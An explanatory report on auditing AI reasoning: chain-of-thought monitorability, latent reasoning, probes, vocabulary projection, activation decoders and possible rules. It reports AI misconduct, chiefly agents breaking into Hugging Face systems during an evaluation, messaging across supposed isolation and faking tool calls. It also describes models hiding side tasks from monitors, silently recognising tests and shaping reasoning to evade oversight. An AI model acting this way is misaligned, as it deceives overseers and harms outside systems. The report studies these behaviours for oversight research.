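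OpenAI also measures controllability, which is how often a model obeys instructions about its own reasoning. For example, researchers may ask it to solve a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in its chain of thought. A high score is a bad sign for oversight because it means the model can change what a monitor sees. Low scores seemed reassuring in March 2026, as the title of OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* suggests. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that in the Astra tests, GPT-5.5 Thinking obeyed 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9% when the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long.

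When OpenAI released Astra, it said it was confident that architectural changes had not caused the fall in monitorability. It linked the fall to Astra's greater ability to do tasks without writing out the steps. Both statements can be true only if something other than those changes gave Astra that ability.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) is a broader study of causes, covering models from GPT-5 to Astra. It uses two indirect measures, the ability to reason without a chain of thought and controllability. Models that predicted text better after pretraining could do more without writing, and some architectural changes also increased this ability. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, could increase controllability, as could training on text written by other models. The study concludes that models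 will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

That conclusion depends on how well the two measures track monitorability, and OpenAI calls them imperfect. The Russian edition of Inc. reports that in some tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors. It also lists lower computing costs among the reasons for shorter reasoning. The finding about architecture complicates OpenAI's first explanation, because a design that helps a model work without text could reduce monitorability indirectly, though the finding doesn't establish that this happened with Astra.

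Reinforcement learning has no single effect on monitorability, so an office should repeat its tests after any further training. In the study behind OpenAI's March announcement, training on problems with checkable answers reduced controllability by more than a factor of ten, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*. Guan and colleagues followed two large training runs and found that monitorability rose early and then stayed roughly level, apart from a dip in the middle of one run. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that the early rise depends on the training data, and that varied data and instruction-following examples are critical to it. Allowing longer text during training could limit the gain in monitorability even when it improved performance.

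### Training for monitorability

Training can also make reasoning more informative. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a high level of mutual information between the reasoning and the output. Mutual information measures how much reading one reduces uncertainty about the other:

$$I(R;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid R).$$

Here R is the reasoning, Y is the output and H is uncertainty, measured in bits. If the office approves half its claims, a reader starts with one bit of uncertainty about each decision. If the reasoning lets the reader predict the decision correctly 90% of the time, about 0.47 bits remain, so the reasoning supplied about 0.53 bits of information.

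High mutual information is not enough for monitoring, because text that said only "refuse" would remove all uncertainty about the decision without giving any reason for it. The ICLR paper proves that some mutual information is necessary for monitoring but not sufficient.

Bakker and Anwar tested the method on three models whose earlier training had made their reasoning harder to monitor, in one case by compressing the text. Monitorability improved in all three. The method also made it easier for monitors to predict unsafe responses from models whose reasoning had not been degraded. These results don't show that the method would work on a model like Astra, which may write less because it needs less written reasoning.

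Rewarding a model for its reasoning is also controversial, because a model penalised for text that a monitor flags may learn to remove the evidence and keep the behaviour. OpenAI therefore tries to avoid strong training pressure on chains of thought. It has graded them by accident during some training runs, but concluded that the effect on monitorability was probably small. An outside reviewer wrote in Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused. Bakker and Anwar's method uses no monitor and no labels for good or bad behaviour, so it avoids training directly against a monitor.

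### Keeping rules, notes and tool calls on file

A model may state in its reasoning trace that it checked a date or followed the current rule. To check whether it did, an auditor needs records that the model doesn't write. The office needs to store enough of these records with each claim to reconstruct the decision later.

| Record | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|
| Text and version number of every rule the model received | Whether each rule was in force on the day of the decision |
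| Search query and results | Whether the search missed a relevant rule |
| Each tool call, with its input, reply and time | Whether a check that the reasoning mentions took place |
| Model version, instructions and sampling settings | Which system made the decision, and how to run it again |
| Reasoning and decision | Whether the stated grounds support the outcome |

Editors should add a new version of a rule without overwriting the old one, and the record should show who made the change and when it took effect. Notes that a model writes for its own later use should be versioned and recorded in the same way. If the model writes down a mistaken reading of rule 7 and retrieves that note for later claims, the office can use the note's history to find every decision it could have affected.

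The text is easy to store. At about four bytes per token, the 7,320 tokens of a Design A claim take up about 29 kilobytes, so 100,000 claims a day need 2.9 gigabytes. If the office stores each version of the rulebook once and keeps only a reference to it with each claim, the total falls to about 0.5 gigabytes a day, or just under 100 gigabytes for six months. Search results and tool replies would add to this.

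With these records, the office can replay a claim by giving the same model the same input and the stored tool replies. It doesn't call the live tools because their answers may have changed. The new run may still differ from the original because models usually choose tokens partly at random. Even with random choice turned off, small numerical differences on a busy server can change the output. A replay can't prove what happened the first time, but 20 replays can show whether the model reaches the same decision nearly every time or only about half the time.

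Replay also requires the original model. The office can keep the 60 gigabytes of weights if it runs the model itself. If it uses a commercial service, the provider may withdraw that version before the dispute arises.

### Whether the model used the passage it cited

A cited rule can support a decision without having influenced it. The model may have decided from memory and then found a passage that fits. Wallat and colleagues (2024) distinguished citation correctness (the passage supports the statement) from citation faithfulness (the model relied on the passage). In their experiments, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful.

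The office can test whether the model relied on a passage it cites by changing that passage. Suppose the model refuses a claim that arrived on day 40 and cites a 30-day limit in rule 14. The office changes the limit to 60 days in a copy of the rules and runs the claim 20 times with each version. If the model refuses every time with the original and only twice with the edited copy, the passage clearly affects the decision. If it still refuses 19 times with the edited copy, it is probably relying on something else, such as a limit it memorised in training or another rule in the prompt.

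Deleting the passage is a weaker test. If two rules state the same limit, deleting only one may not change the model's decision, even though the model used both. The office would have to delete or edit both together. This matters for the weekly rule changes, because a model that cites the new rule but applies a limit from its weights will look up to date until the two limits differ.

### Who can read the raw reasoning

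An office that runs its own model can store every token of reasoning, but customers of commercial services often can't. Guan and colleagues had to exclude Google's Gemini 2.5 and 3 series and Anthropic's Claude 4 series from their comparison because those services returned only summaries of the reasoning. A summary may omit the odd sentence an auditor is looking for, and the customer has no original to compare it with.

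Even official testers may have limited access. OpenAI temporarily asked the UK AI Security Institute to use only OpenAI models to process raw reasoning. Exame reports that, according to the institute, this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. The restriction also prevented the institute from using another company's model as a monitor, an obvious way to check for blind spots shared by OpenAI's models.

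Regulators may get some of this information from developers. The position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* recommended in 2025 that developers consider how their decisions affect monitorability. According to The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes monitorability in what developers report to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees such models. Such a report describes the model in general, so the claims office would still need its own record to explain an individual refusal.

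### The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack

The largest public audit after an incident began when OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. OpenAI gave two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, access to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration…* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

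Logs of actions and messages can establish how many agents took part and what they did, but are less useful for establishing why. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scoring worked, not to steal the answers. An intrusion for either purpose could look much the same in a server log. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, who led its inquiry, wrote that the investigation would have been much harder without reasoning transcripts, according to Infobae. This was his judgement from working with the evidence, not a measurement.

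The case also shows how much outside auditors depend on the company they audit. Tomek Korbak, who co-wrote *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, coordinated with METR on OpenAI's behalf. OpenAI dismissed him and two other safety employees around the start of October. According to Understanding AI, Korbak wrote that the only reason the company gave him was his communication with METR, while OpenAI said that the three had mishandled sensitive information. Whichever account is right, an audit is easier to trust if a contract states in advance what the auditors may see and whom they may discuss it with.

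### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act will require logs for systems that it classes as high-risk. This class would probably include a system that decides eligibility for essential public benefits, but probably not one that handles ordinary property insurance claims.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates. Article 19 requires the provider, which develops the system or markets it under its own name, to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. Article 26 places a similar duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

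These duties were due to apply from August 2026 to systems in listed areas such as public benefits. An amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The National Law Review reported the change in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

None of the three articles mentions chains of thought, so an office could probably comply without keeping any written reasoning. Design B would also need logs of its inputs, model versions and decisions. If claimants have a year to appeal, the office may have to keep its records for longer than the six months the Act requires, whichever design it uses. Data protection law limits how long it can keep them, since both the claim and the reasoning may contain medical or financial details.

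## Auditing reasoning that leaves no text

Design B leaves no written account of how the model reached a decision, so an auditor has to run the model again and either change its input or examine its activations. The same methods can help with Design A when the written reasoning is incomplete. An auditor would normally try them in the order below, starting with the one that needs the least access.

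| Tool | What the auditor needs | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural tests | Permission to run the model on new inputs | That a change in the input changes the decision |
| Probes | Activations, and examples with known labels | That the activations contain a particular piece of information |
| Vocabulary projection | Activations and the model's output matrix | Which words or numbers a vector is closest to producing |
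| Trained decoders | Activations, and enough computing power to train two more models | A hypothesis, in plain language, about what a vector represents |
| Interventions | The ability to change activations during a run | That a vector affects the answer |

### Changing the input and cutting the reasoning short

The office can test whether a clerk's note influenced a refusal the same way it tests a cited rule, by running the claim 20 times with the note and 20 times without it. This works whatever happens inside the model. The test can mislead if the edit changes more than the auditor intended. For instance, changing a claim's date may bring it under a different version of the rules. Auditors also can't test every combination of facts, since 30 yes-or-no facts can be combined in about a billion ways.

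An auditor can also vary how many vectors a latent reasoning model produces before it answers. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, did this by applying the vector methods Coconut and CODI to both GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.2-1B. They allowed six vectors per question and stopped the reasoning early to see when the answer settled.

On two sets of logic puzzles, the latent models nearly always gave the same answer without their vectors as with them. Models that wrote out their steps needed, on average, 47% to 98% of those steps before their answer stopped changing. On the GSM8K maths problems, the latent models needed 23% to 69% of their vectors, while the models that wrote out their steps needed 91% to 99% of them.

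Dilgren and Wiegreffe then trained models that could answer immediately, reason in writing first, or reason with vectors first, so that all three modes shared the same training. On the logic puzzles, using vectors changed accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points compared with answering immediately. On GSM8K, the effect ranged from a loss of 2.4 points to a gain of 5.9. An auditor should therefore run the early-stopping test before trying to decode anything. If the answer doesn't depend on the vectors, the model probably worked it out in its ordinary layers while reading the question, and a decoded vector wouldn't explain the decision.

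### Training a probe

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of a run from the model's activations. The simplest kind multiplies each number in an activation vector h by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}.$$

Here w is the list of learned weights and b is a constant. To detect the influence of clerks' notes, the office could run several thousand old claims through the model with and without a note, and label those where the note changed the decision. It would train the probe on activations from the runs with the note. The probe could then screen each new claim as the model processes it, without a second run.

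A probe can appear to work when it has learned nothing useful. Suppose each vector has 6,000 numbers and the office has only 1,000 labelled claims. A linear probe can then separate almost any two groups of those claims, even random ones, so it must be judged by its accuracy on claims outside the training set. A probe that passes this check may still be detecting something that tends to accompany the note's influence, such as the note's length.

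A model's activations can also contain information that the model doesn't use. The position paper *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (Wang, 2026) therefore treats probe results as only suggestive until an intervention confirms them.

A measure can also show a pattern because it was trained to show it. In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained a function whose value should fall at every step from the question to the answer, and found that it fell steadily in 99.0% of cases. They interpret this as structured progress towards a solution, but a function that had only learned to tell earlier positions from later ones could produce the same result.

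### Comparing written and latent reasoning

*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) uses probes and text-reading monitors to test whether latent reasoning is harder to monitor than written reasoning. The paper compares versions of Llama-3.2-1B trained to answer immediately, write out their steps or reason in vectors. The versions that reason in vectors were trained with CODI or SIM-CoT, a variant of CODI that also trains a decoder to turn each vector back into the written step it replaces.

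In one hint test, the user suggested the correct answer. A model counted as relying on the hint if it gave that answer only when the hint was present, and the monitor had to detect this by seeing only the run with the hint. At first, some models did not use the hints as intended. On GSM8K, the hint lowered CODI's accuracy from 55.5% to 30.7%. The researchers therefore trained all the models to exploit hints, so the behaviour they measured was artificial.

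The table shows how well probes on the answer's activations detected reliance. The score, AUROC, is the chance that a probe ranks a random case of reliance above a random case without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. "Familiar" data comes from the same source as the probe's training data. The familiar scores here are calculated from the reported scores on new data and the reported changes.

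| Model | Familiar maths | New maths | Familiar common-sense questions | New common-sense questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Written steps | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| CODI | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| SIM-CoT | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

The type of reasoning made little difference on maths. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that monitorability depends more on the task and on access to the model's internals than on whether the reasoning is written. This conclusion warrants some caution because, as the last column shows, the probe did little better than guessing on SIM-CoT when the questions were new.

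The task mattered most for monitors that read text. A language model trained to read the written steps scored about 0.92 on familiar maths but 0.68 on familiar common-sense questions. In maths, the final answer contradicted the last written calculation in 79% of cases where the monitored model relied on the hint, compared with 4% of other cases. Common-sense questions allow many plausible arguments for the same answer, so the monitored model could usually write something that fitted the hint. When the researchers replaced the reasoning in cases where it relied on the hint with reasoning from a random question, the mismatch was obvious and the monitor's score rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

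In the claims office, calculating a deadline resembles the maths problems, and deciding whether damage was accidental resembles the common-sense questions. Written reasoning is therefore likely to expose an improper influence more often in deadline calculations. The probe could flag that the note had influenced the answer in either kind of decision, but it wouldn't show which rule the model had applied.

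### Projecting vectors onto the vocabulary

At the end of a forward pass, the model multiplies its last vector by an output matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. Vocabulary projection, also called the logit lens, applies the same calculation to a vector that the model never turns into a word, which gives the auditor a ranked list of tokens.

In one of Dilgren and Wiegreffe's examples, someone solves three crosswords that take 10 minutes each and eight sudokus that take five minutes each. The correct working is 3 × 10 = 30, 8 × 5 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. When the researchers projected Coconut's vectors onto the vocabulary, 30, 40 and 70 ranked highest at successive points in the reasoning.

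To check whether such examples were typical, they searched the top 10 tokens at each position for every step of a known correct solution. With Coconut on GPT-2, they found a complete solution for 65% of the problems the model got right, and for 93% when the search could also use numbers from the question. For the other three models, the figures were 8% to 17% without the question's numbers and 65% to 71% with them. Those models' vectors generally held the results of calculations but not the numbers used in them.

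Solutions taken at random from other problems appeared only 2% to 8% of the time, even with the best of five attempts. This comparison probably understates the risk of a false match, because a random solution seldom uses the numbers in the question. A stricter test would use wrong calculations built from the same numbers. The correct solution also appeared in 24% to 36% of the problems that the models got wrong, so finding it in the vectors doesn't prove that the model followed it.

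Dilgren and Wiegreffe's second method deals with part of this problem and doesn't need a known solution. Suppose a claim covers three hotel nights at £80 and a vector projects to 240. The model may have multiplied 3 by 80, but 240 could have come from other numbers in the claim. The auditor changes £80 to £90 and runs the model again. If the same vector now projects to 270, it is much more likely that the model multiplied the number of nights by the price. The researchers made three such changes for each step and linked the confirmed steps into a full solution.

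With Coconut on GPT-2, they found a full solution for 93% of correct answers when at least one of the three checks had to succeed for each step, and 67% when all three had to. The rate was up to 62 percentage points lower for wrong answers. An office might therefore send a claim to a clerk when the method can't reconstruct the decision. But results were up to 49 points lower with Coconut on the larger Llama model than on GPT-2. The test also covered only 460 problems, chosen because every number in them was distinct and fitted into a single token.

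The method may also miss parts of a longer calculation. Dilgren and Wiegreffe describe an experiment by Liang and Pan in which CODI's vectors contained the intermediate results of short chains but not the middle results of chains with three or more steps. The method could therefore miss large parts of a chain of 16 cross-references. Dilgren and Wiegreffe also cite work on a recurrent-depth model in which projection became less meaningful as depth increased.

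### Anthropic's global workspace paper

Ordinary projection treats a vector from a middle layer as if it had the same format as one from the last layer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper from Anthropic, introduces a correction called the Jacobian lens. For each layer, the researchers measured how a small change in an activation alters the model's final vectors at the current and later positions. They averaged this effect over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix J for the layer. The reading is then

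$$\text{lens}(h) = \text{softmax}\big(W\,\text{norm}(J h)\big),$$

where W is the output matrix, norm rescales the vector and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The top tokens are words that the activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later, across many contexts.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to count to five while introspecting, the lens showed "halfway" and "done" as the count progressed, though neither word was in the prompt or the reply. The lens also showed "secretly" and "trick" in a model trained to write malicious code.

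The paper's title refers to a neuroscience theory that the brain makes a small share of its information available to many processes at once. The representations the lens detects seem to play a similar role in Claude. When the researchers suppressed them, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with complex internal reasoning. This is encouraging for auditors because unwritten steps matter most in complex reasoning.

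However, Anthropic found that these representations are not involved in most of what the model does, including recalling simple facts. A reading with no sign of trouble therefore doesn't rule out a problem with the decision. The basic lens also covers only concepts that fit into a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers.

### Turning activations into sentences

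Sentences can express more than a ranked list of tokens. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two models to work as a pair. The first, which starts as a copy of the model under study, receives one activation and writes a description of it. The second reads only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. If h is the activation, z is the description and R is the second model, training minimises the average of

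$$\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2.$$

Anthropic explains that nobody knows what an activation encodes, so researchers can't check a description of it directly. Instead, they measure how accurately the activation can be reconstructed from the description. On a scale where 0 means always guessing the average activation and 1 means a perfect copy, the trained pairs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Two models trained this way could develop a private code that only looks like English. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so there was little sign of a code.

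In one audit, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool and then relied on its own answer. A separate method that traces influence through the network supported this account. Similarly, a log in the claims office would show that the model had called the date calculator, but not whether it had used the result.

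The descriptions also contain many false statements. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, statements about general themes were correct about 64% of the time, while specific quotations or numbers were correct only 24% of the time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend looking for themes that recur across neighbouring tokens, since true statements recur more often. They could measure error rates only for statements about the input text, which anyone can check, so the error rates for statements about the model's reasoning remain unknown.

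This matters for the method's best-known use, detecting when a model recognises a test without mentioning it. The Decoder reports that the measured rate of recognition exceeded 5% in 10 of 16 evaluations, while the model's stated recognition was close to zero in most of them. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the whole transcript if any one token's description referred to a test. If one description in 1,000 referred to a test by mistake, and the mistakes were independent, these mistakes alone would flag about 5% of transcripts.

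Comparisons between conditions are better evidence. The measured rate was higher on evaluations than in real use, and it fell when the researchers made them more realistic. Both results are consistent with the method detecting something real, but they don't show that any particular description is correct.

The Decoder also reports a trial in which AI agents investigated a model that researchers had trained to misbehave. Without access to the model's training data, agents that could read the descriptions found the underlying cause in 12% of runs, while those using other tools almost never did. That is useful progress, but agents with the descriptions still missed the cause in 88% of runs.

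### Changing a vector and watching the answer

An auditor can test whether a vector affects the answer by deleting it, altering it or replacing it with one from another run, then letting the model continue. Reading the vector cannot show this. Dilgren and Wiegreffe report that Cywiński and colleagues (2025) used replacement to confirm that CODI needed the intermediate results stored in its vectors. In three-step maths problems, the third and fifth vectors held the first two results.

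Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, set one of six latent vectors to zero and counted how often the answer changed. They tested Coconut and CODI on three models with up to four billion parameters. On GSM8K, this changed 10% to 20% of answers, or more, in several models, depending on the vector. On common-sense questions, it mostly changed fewer than 10%. However, a vector of zeros is unlike anything the model normally processes, so some answers may have changed because the unusual input disrupted the model, not because it lost an intermediate result.

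In experiments, changing a step in written reasoning mainly affected the next step. In latent reasoning, the effect often skipped ahead, sometimes from an early vector straight to the last. An auditor therefore can't assume that reading the vectors in order will show the argument in order.

Chang and colleagues found that removing all the latent vectors changed only 10.7% of answers, and keeping the first vector reduced this to 8.7%. About nine answers in 10 therefore didn't depend on any of the vectors, although the researchers call the early ones critical. Written reasoning affected the answer far more in this experiment. Replacing it with the reasoning from another problem changed 95.0% of answers, compared with 2.5% when the latent vectors were replaced in the same way.

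Small edits that pushed an early vector towards the correct answer had a larger effect, changing between 21.5% and 24.1% of answers. This shows that a vector can steer the model, but not that it normally does, because the researchers used the correct answer to choose the direction of the edit.

An auditor can also test a decoded description by intervening on the model. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description to refer to a mouse and converted the difference between the two versions into a change in the activation. The model switched rhymes about half the time. In another test, the user asked for an odd number, but the prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made the model choose odd numbers more often. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so it probably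 changed how the model represented the reward rather than simply promoting a particular word.

### Whether vectors could be easier to audit than text

One argument for latent reasoning is that it could eventually be easier to audit than written reasoning. A model uses the same weights to write its reasoning and its answers, so training that rewards good-looking answers may also make the reasoning look better than the computation behind it. Latent reasoning consists of vectors, which don't resemble answers, so the same training may distort them less. Each vector may also hold a whole thought that an auditor could decode on its own, whereas a written thought is spread over many words that depend on one another.

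The evidence that whole thoughts can be decoded is mixed. Vectors in Coconut and CODI often contain a recognisable intermediate result, but rarely the operation that produced it. A claims auditor needs both, because a vector that projected to "refuse" wouldn't show which rule the model had applied or how it had interpreted that rule. Li and colleagues found that influence skips between steps, which is another reason to doubt that each vector can be understood alone.

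No experiment described here tested whether vectors stay informative under pressure to look good. Ferreira and colleagues list this as an open question and cite work showing that models can learn to hide information from probes. Latent reasoning is still subject to some of this pressure, because training that rewards the answer also changes the vectors that lead to it.

The vectors may be readable because of how the models were trained. Coconut and CODI both learn from written solutions, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that projection may not work on models that develop latent reasoning without such solutions. Even with SIM-CoT's extra training to match the written steps, its decoder produced little except variations on "People …", whatever the common-sense question.

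These experiments on latent reasoning used models of 124 million to eight billion parameters, and many of the tasks were short arithmetic problems, whereas the office's model has 30 billion parameters and would have to interpret rules. Anthropic tested its tools on much larger models, but those models don't pass vectors to themselves as Coconut does. It is therefore uncertain whether either set of results applies to a large latent reasoning model.

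### Keeping access to the right model

The office can store each claim's input and decision, keep the model's weights, and recompute the activations if someone disputes the claim, instead of storing the activations for every claim. If its model had 70 layers and vectors of 6,000 numbers, with two bytes for each number, the activations for Design B's 520 tokens would take up about 437 megabytes per claim, or 44 terabytes a day.

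Keeping the weights is harder under Design B because they change every week. A year of weekly versions at 60 gigabytes each takes about 3.1 terabytes, which is manageable. But a probe or decoder trained on one version may be inaccurate on the next, so the office would have to retest its tools after each update.

Commercial AI services normally return text and not activations, so an outside auditor with only customer access can run behavioural tests but none of the other four methods. Anyone with enough computing power can use the trained decoders that Anthropic has released for some open models, including Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B. For a closed model, the developer would have to give the auditor access or run the tools itself.

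If the developer runs the tools, the auditor can still check how well they work. The auditor could ask a third party to train a hidden fault into a copy of the model, such as refusing claims from one postcode, and see whether the developer's team finds it without being told what to look for.

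## Setting limits on unwritten reasoning in frontier models

The claims office can test a commercial model before buying it, but the developer decides how much of its reasoning appears as text. A developer that moves reasoning into activations may get a faster or cheaper product, and its customers share the gain. Much of the harm from lost auditability falls on others, such as claimants who dispute a refusal, outside investigators, and companies whose systems an AI agent might attack. Economists call this an externality, and it gives developers too little reason to keep reasoning readable, even if they value readability themselves.

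Some AI safety researchers therefore want a limit on how much frontier models, the most capable of their time, can reason without writing anything down. The argument has four premises:

1. Reading a model's reasoning is a useful form of oversight.
2. Some architectures leave less of that reasoning to read.
3. Competition rewards companies that adopt those architectures.
4. Once companies had switched, they would find it hard to switch back.

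### Whether readable reasoning is worth protecting

*Chain of Thought Monitorability*, the 2025 joint paper led by Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, gives two reasons why a model's plans might appear in its text. A transformer needs the text as working memory when a task is hard enough, and on easier tasks it may write out its reasoning only because it tends to. Models have written "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage" before misbehaving. According to the paper, it is unclear how often they needed to write such plans down, which matters because a model that does so only out of habit could stop.

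Even when a model needs to write out its reasoning, it may leave out the incriminating part. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra describes a related test, in which the model had to solve an extra maths problem without alerting a monitor. A monitor that saw both the reasoning and the actions caught it every time. That is somewhat reassuring, but the monitor had instructions to look for unrelated maths, and in real use nobody would know what to look for.

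Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research gives another reason to protect readable reasoning. The agents in the Hugging Face attack faked some of their tool calls. He argues that if they had been able to reason at length in their activations, they could have built an elaborate false record without revealing it in the text.

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI thinks the industry shouldn't coordinate around readable reasoning, because it is so fragile that any safety strategy that depends on it will eventually fail. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that eventual failure is no reason to break a useful tool before anything can replace it. Achiam's argument is a good reason to invest in alternatives, but it doesn't show that losing readable reasoning now would do little harm. How much harm it would do depends largely on how soon the alternatives arrive. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" predicted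 that monitors based on a model's internals would match or beat text monitors within a year, but Greenblatt doubted it.

### How much of the problem is architecture

Astral Codex Ten illustrates the risk from architecture with a harmful plan that takes 1,000 layers of computation to work out. A 100-layer model would have to write something down several times before finishing the plan, so a monitor could notice. A model that looped those 100 layers 10 times could finish it without writing anything down, and so could an ordinary model with 1,000 layers. A rule that restricted only loops would therefore miss the risk from very deep models without loops.

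Pachocki accepts that OpenAI's ability to rely on written reasoning is diminishing, and gives three reasons, none of which involves loops. First, models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, tools and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to keep training pressure off the reasoning. Second, models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. Third, better pretraining lets them do more without writing their reasoning down.

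If Pachocki is right, a ban on looped models would leave most of the decline in place. It could still prevent a much larger decline, because looping could let a model run thousands of dependent steps between tokens, which none of his three causes does. OpenAI's November study suggests that architecture may also have contributed a little to the decline so far.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

The Information's report on Astra's recurrent depth, published on 1 September 2026, alarmed many safety researchers. Hashim reports that Greenblatt said the development, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reacted with an expletive. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research worried most that a company that had made loops work could then greatly increase their number.

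Critics feared a move towards "neuralese", their word for long chains of reasoning in vectors that people can't read. Pachocki replied within hours that Astra's depth was limited, and some critics softened. Thomas Larsen, also of the AI Futures Project, said the architecture was less bad than he had assumed. Kokotajlo thanked Pachocki for keeping the depth low, but still found the direction worrying and asked him to help set up an industry-wide standard.

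Other researchers had been less alarmed from the start. One compared modest looping to stacking a few more layers, and said she would change her mind if models did something like 100 passes' worth of computation before each token. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said he was not too worried about a model with twice GPT-4's effective depth, but thought the risk of sliding towards many more loops was very serious.

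Pachocki's figure answers the fear that Astra already reasons mostly in vectors, but not Shlegeris's concern about what OpenAI could do later. It also doesn't satisfy people who think no company should weaken monitorability, even slightly, to improve performance. According to Hashim, they regard any such step as "crossing the Rubicon" because it breaks a norm that other companies might otherwise have kept.

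### Why fully latent models may not arrive soon

Companies have clear commercial reasons to use loops. Understanding AI explains that a model with 100 layers looped twice might reason nearly as well as one with 200 layers, while using less memory and costing less to run. Vectors can also carry far more information than words. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, whereas a vector of 6,000 numbers at 16 bits each can hold 96,000 bits. Much of that capacity may hold nothing useful, so the gain in reasoning could be far smaller than the gain in capacity.

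*13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, a post written before Astra's release, collects the reasons for and against a full switch. One obstacle is that models that pass vectors from one token to the next are slow to train. Recurrent depth largely avoids this problem, which may be why it reached a flagship model first, if the reports about Astra are correct.

Depth also limits how much data a company can use. Training runs rarely last longer than six months, and the model must finish processing one batch of data before it starts the next. When this sequential processing is the bottleneck, doubling a model's depth roughly halves the number of batches that fit into the run. Larger batches can compensate, but only up to the size where increasing them further barely improves training.

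Readable reasoning has commercial value too. Customers use it to find out why a model misunderstood an instruction, and developers use it to build filters against misuse. Micah Carroll, a safety researcher at OpenAI, expects monitorability to become a major bottleneck for responsible developers. It could become one for other developers too if customers refuse to trust agents that nobody can monitor.

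These obstacles make a sudden move to fully latent models less likely, but they protect less against a gradual one. The post's observation that no recurrent language model worked at scale may already be out of date because of Astra. Its safety discussion is also pessimistic about whether companies would keep reasoning readable if latent models became much more capable.

### Whether companies could switch back

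Alex Mallen, another critic of Astra's reported design, argued that groups of agents might start communicating in vectors because it is more efficient, which would make it very hard to return to language. A company that did return would also have to give up performance its customers had come to expect, while its competitors did not.

The premise that a switch to latent reasoning would be hard to reverse has the least support, because no frontier company is known to have fully switched and then tried to go back. A company could keep an older model in service or train a successor with fewer loops, so the obstacle would be more financial than technical. Rules would still cost a company less if they took effect before it had built its products around latent reasoning.

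### What the joint paper recommended

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* recommended that developers create standard tests of monitorability, publish the results in system cards, and use the scores when deciding whether to train or release a model, but it did not propose a ban. If a model's reasoning became less readable during training, for example, the developer might go back to an earlier version. A company that chose a less monitorable architecture would document the decision in the system card.

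The paper also allowed for trade-offs. Training a model directly on its reasoning might make it behave much better while making it only slightly harder to monitor, and a firm promise never to train on the reasoning would rule that out. The paper made no recommendation on showing the reasoning to users, because complaints could push developers to train the model to write reasoning that looks safe. Pachocki gives a similar reason for OpenAI's decision to hide the reasoning of its first reasoning model.

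In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak said most policies in this area involve complicated trade-offs, but he saw no significant downside to developing measures of monitorability and using them in decisions.

### Four possible rules

| Rule | What it would measure | How a developer could get round it | How others could misread it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on serial depth | The longest run of computation before readable text | Train the model to do more within the cap | As proof that the text is honest |
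| Minimum monitorability score | How well a monitor detects chosen behaviours in tests | Train on the tests, or pick a stronger monitor | As the detection rate in real use |
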